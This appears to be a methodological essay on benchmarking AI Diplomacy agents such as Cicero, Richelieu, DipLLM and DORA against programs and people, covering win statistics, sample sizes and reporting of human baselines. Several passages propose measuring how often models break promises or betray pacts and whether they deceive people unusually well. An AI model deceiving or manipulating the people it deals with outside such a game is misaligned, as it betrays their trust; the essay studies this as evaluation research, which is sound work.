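A model can play thousands of games against a program, and some Diplomacy programs have a record against people. Cicero is the best known because it averaged nearly twice an equal share of the points in 40 league games. Two projects have used it as a benchmark.

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) adds modules to a general-purpose model such as GPT-4. These modules assess the other players, set goals and recall lessons from games the agent played against copies of itself. In full-press games, Richelieu held three or four seats and Cicero held the rest.

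| Seats | Wins per Richelieu seat | Wins per Cicero seat |
|---|---|---|
| Four Richelieu, three Cicero | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Three Richelieu, four Cicero | 6.7% | 6.1% |

Guan and colleagues say the improvement in win rate was not significant. They typically played 1,000 games per test. With that many games in each arrangement, two equally good players would show a combined gap at least this large about one time in ten.

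More than half the games had no winner, though, and Richelieu finished those with the most centres more often than Cicero did. Counting both wins and these centre leads, Richelieu came first in about 61 per cent of the games when it held four of the seven seats and 46 per cent when it held three. Equal players would have come first in 57 and 43 per cent. That lead is hard to attribute to luck, so Richelieu was probably slightly better than Cicero in these games.

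The result for GPT-4 without the modules is more relevant to model-only tournaments. It won 0.4 per cent of the time and lost 95 per cent, either because it was eliminated or because another power won. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a strong benchmark can expose weak play that a game among seven copies of GPT-4 would not, since that game would still have produced a winner or a leader.

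DipLLM, the trained version of Llama 3, also faced Cicero, but only in no-press games. In a group of five programs, DipLLM scored 23.0 per cent and Cicero 20.8 per cent. In most of these tests, both played without search, which means they did not look ahead before choosing their orders.

Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM won more than an equal share of games, one in seven, against a version of Cicero that used search. But a table in their appendix lists DipLLM's win rate as 13.1 per cent, slightly below that share. The opponent in that table is DipNet according to the text but Cicero according to the caption. It was more likely Cicero, because DipLLM scored far better against DipNet elsewhere.

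In another group, DipLLM scored 60.7 per cent, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3, DeepSeek-R1 14.6 and GPT-4o 3.7. This is good evidence that general-purpose models of early 2025 chose much worse moves than a small, specially trained model. R1 was also one of the 18 models in *AI Diplomacy*, so a model could have ranked among the best there without playing to a high standard.

### Where the chain breaks

If A beats B and B beats people, A does not necessarily beat people. No-press Diplomacy is a rare case where we can check this inference, because DORA, SearchBot and people have all played one another.

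- DORA beats SearchBot. A single SearchBot scored 1.1 per cent against six DORAs.
- SearchBot beats people. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, entered it anonymously in 116 games on webDiplomacy. It scored 26.6 per cent and ranked 17th among 901 no-press players.
- DORA should therefore beat people easily. In the tournament that *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports, it played 50 games, each against six people. It scored 13 per cent and came 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games.

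The chain fails because DORA's conventions help it only among its own copies. The reverse test in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, which seated one DORA with six SearchBots, was a much better guide to its results with people. DORA scored 11 per cent in that test and 13 per cent with people. Seating one copy of a model with six programs that play like people is therefore a better way to predict how it will do among people.

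Before the tournament, its researchers ran a test of this kind, with opponents drawn mainly from eight programs built on human play. They then entered four of the tested programs in the games with people.

| Program | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The scores among people have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so the two columns agree about as well as one could expect. Four programs are too few to prove that the method always works, but the result is encouraging for no-press games.

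Using Cicero to compare models indirectly with people has more weaknesses in full press. Richelieu held several seats, so its copies may have understood each other better than they understood Cicero, whereas in the league Cicero was the only AI playing with people. DipLLM never played against the version of Cicero that people faced, which could send messages.

A player may also succeed by exploiting the quirks of one opponent. Gray and colleagues tested an early BRBot, which calculates its best reply to a program that imitates people. Against six copies of the imitator, BRBot scored 69.3 per cent and SearchBot 52.7. But BRBot did worse when the two met, scoring 11.1 per cent against six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17.2 per cent against six BRBots. Anyone who had compared them only by their results against the imitator would have wrongly picked BRBot. Similarly, a team that tunes its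 model until it beats Cicero could end up with one that merely exploits Cicero's quirks.

### Records of human games

The figures for Kimi-K2 and the other models lack a human promise-breaking rate for comparison. Running the two model judges on archives of human games would provide one.

Wongkamjan and colleagues have already applied the same rule to people and Cicero. Their software translates a message into the order it promises, and the commitment counts as broken if the player's final orders don't include it.

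Translating messages into moves is the difficult part. To train the software, annotators read 8,878 passages from human games. About half contained no planned move. Of the remaining 4,466, only 598 stated the move in full, because people write things like "I will support you there" and rely on the reader to know which unit they mean. Language models may spell out their promises more fully. If so, a judge would catch a larger share of the models' promises than of people's, and the two rates wouldn't be comparable. Experts would need to check a sample of messages from both.

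Archives can also show what people did in a particular position. A researcher could collect several hundred turns in which a player had a pact with a neighbour and could take one of that neighbour's centres. The model would receive each position, along with the messages the player had seen, and write orders. If the players attacked in 15 per cent of these positions and the model in 40 per cent, the researcher could reasonably call the model more treacherous than those players, at least on a single turn. The test requires no new games with people. Its main weakness is that the model takes over a relationship somebody else built, and might have kept a pact it had made itself. The model may also have seen some of the games in training.

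Agreement with human choices is useful evidence about a model's style but poor evidence about its strength. Gray and colleagues trained an imitation program that predicted about 63 per cent of human orders correctly and scored 20.2 per cent against six DipNets. They then turned it into SearchBot by letting it look ahead one turn and depart from the human choice when another looked better, and its score rose to 51.1 per cent.

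A small panel of experts can probably spot a bad player from the game records, but it can't be relied on to rank the good ones. After the tournament with Diplodocus, three expert players each reviewed 28 games without knowing which program was which. All three considered DORA weak, and each chose one of the two versions of Diplodocus as the strongest. But one expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak".

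### A model among people, or a person among models

Live games can seat one model with six people or one person with six models. Gray and colleagues tried both with SearchBot.

In each of the 116 games on webDiplomacy, one SearchBot played with six people. This shows how well a program does among human players, when it has to fit in with their habits and can benefit from their mistakes.

For the other arrangement, the researchers invited the two top finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in three programs. In each game, one expert played against six copies of a program. The experts played 35 games between them against each program.

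| Six copies of | Expert's score |
|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% |
| The newer imitation program | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

For each country, the experts faced SearchBot last, when they had the most practice, and still did worst against it. This is fairly strong evidence that people couldn't easily exploit SearchBot, but it doesn't prove that SearchBot had no weaknesses. The researchers also trained a program to exploit an imperfect copy of SearchBot, and that program scored at least 42 per cent.

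Testing one person among six models takes a sixth as many people as testing one model among six people, so it costs less. But a low score for the person is ambiguous, because the models may play well or may just coordinate well with each other. An expert who joined six DORAs would probably do as badly as SearchBot did, even though DORA was an average player among people. A high score is ambiguous too, because the models may have been fighting one another, as happened in the games of So Long Sucker.

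One model among six people is the right arrangement for supporting a claim about how a model would do against people. Seating one person with six models is better for finding out whether someone can learn to beat the model, or for studying a future in which most negotiators are machines.

### Hiding which player is the model

If people know which player is the machine, they may single it out, since they have little other reason at the start to attack one neighbour over another. If six people agree to attack a model and it loses, the loss is weak evidence about its skill.

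The organisers of the Diplodocus tournament told players that every game included one AI but not which player it was. This is fairer to the participants than saying nothing, as Meta did in Cicero's league, and it still prevents them from immediately allying against the AI. The AI's identity is harder to hide when players exchange messages, since a language model's phrasing may reveal it.

Organisers also have reason to reveal the model to the other players. People who negotiate with an AI will often know what it is, and experienced Diplomacy players use what they know about each other's habits. Open games show how people treat a model they can identify, in addition to how well it plays, which anonymous games also show. Organisers could run half the games anonymously and half openly, then compare the results.

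### How many games are enough

Suppose that every game has one winner, so an average player wins one game in seven, or 14.3 per cent. A developer believes that its model wins 25 per cent of its games against people. A common standard is to play enough games that a true 25 per cent would show up as a significant result four times in five (80 per cent power), while an average player would produce a false alarm only one time in 20 (the 5 per cent level). The usual approximation is

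n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the average player's share and p₁ is the model's. With p₀ = 1/7 and p₁ = 0.25, this gives

n = (0.686 + 0.364)² / 0.107² ≈ 96 games.

In the 24 games with people that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, people filled 69 seats and played for a little over 200 hours in total, or about 2.9 hours each per game. At that rate, the requirements for games with six people each would be as follows.

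| Games | Smallest true win share that the test would usually detect | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 39% | 350 |
| 40 | about 31% | 700 |
| 96 | about 25% | 1,670 |

Twenty games are therefore enough to detect a dominant player but not one that is only good. A model would have to win at least seven of the 20 to reach significance, and a model whose true win rate is 25% would do so only about one time in five. A disappointing result would therefore be weak evidence that the model is no better than average.

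Counting only wins also wastes information, because second place with 12 centres counts the same as early elimination. The Diplodocus tournament instead scored players by their centre counts, as Cicero's league did. The Diplodocus tournament's standard error of about 4 percentage points after 50 games implies that single-game scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points. With that much variation, roughly 55 games would be enough to distinguish an average score of 25 per cent from one of 14.3 per cent.

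Outright wins can be misleading as well. SearchBot won only 16 of its 116 games, or 13.8 per cent, slightly less than one in seven. It still ranked among the top 2 per cent of players on the site, because many games end in draws and few people often win outright. One in seven is the right benchmark only if each game has exactly one winner or the players divide a fixed number of points.

The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. If the same dozen people played all 96, the result would mostly measure how well the model does against them. The Diplodocus tournament had 62 human players, but one of them played in 57 of the 200 games.

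The model should also play each country equally often, because some are much easier to play than others. Running 98 games instead of 96 would let it play each country 14 times.

### Who the people are

Human scores are hard to interpret without a description of the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as earlier models' results or a summary of expert opinion.

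Reports on benchmarks in other fields often leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that test models on images and text. Forty-nine included a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

In Diplomacy, a program's score depends most on the skill of its opponents. In the test among programs, Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 per cent and SearchBot scored 7. Against people, their scores were nearly equal. SearchBot scored 26.6 per cent against users of webDiplomacy, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 26 and 27 per cent in their tournament. One likely reason is that the tournament, which recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists as well as the website, had stronger players. Organisers should report their participants' ratings or experience, and ideally enter a program such as SearchBot in the same games as a reference point.

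How players are paid affects how they play. The tournament's organisers paid them by the hour because prizes for good results might have tempted them to collude. But players paid by the hour have little reason to fight on when their position is hopeless.

The instructions should give people and models the same goal. On webDiplomacy, draws in most of SearchBot's games split the points equally among the survivors, although SearchBot had been trained with a reward for holding more centres. It scored 26.6 per cent, and would have scored 30.9 per cent if the same games had been scored by centres. Duffy and colleagues prompt their models to expand aggressively and aim for 18 centres. If these models played people who were content with a shared draw, the difference in results would partly reflect their different goals.

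Organisers also need to report what went wrong. The Diplodocus researchers disclosed that a contractor had ended many of the tournament's first 80 or so games too early. Early endings could favour players who expand quickly over those who build up slowly.

### Too expensive, or no longer the right standard?

Cost is a serious objection to testing models against people. In the interviews reported in *More than Marketing?* (2024), many people who use AI benchmarks in their work called the expense of human evaluation a significant deterrent. A new model may also appear before a developer has finished testing the old one.

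But the cost isn't prohibitive for Diplomacy. At $20 an hour, 1,670 hours would cost about $33,000, and 55 games scored by centres would cost about $19,000. Patel spent about $20,000 on games of Blood on the Clocktower that involved no people.

The objection does hold when a claim is only about models. A developer that wants to know whether a new version writes fewer invalid orders, or which of two models does better against Devstral-Small, would learn nothing more by hiring human players. The same is true for a company whose model will negotiate only with other companies' models.

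Models still need to be compared with human players, even if they have overtaken people in many fields. In chess, the best programs are so far ahead that a game against a person reveals little about which program is stronger, but programs had to play people to establish that lead. General ability is a poor substitute for that test. Among the nine models in McPheeters's benchmark, the correlation between the StarCraft ranking and a widely used index of general ability was only 0.26.

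Even a model that plays far better than any person might be bad at winning people's trust or unusually good at deceiving them. Testing these claims requires human players, however strong models become, because the claims are about how people react. The participants in *More than Marketing?* similarly considered human evaluation irreplaceable for models that people use directly. A developer who can't afford it can still publish a ranking of models without making claims about people.
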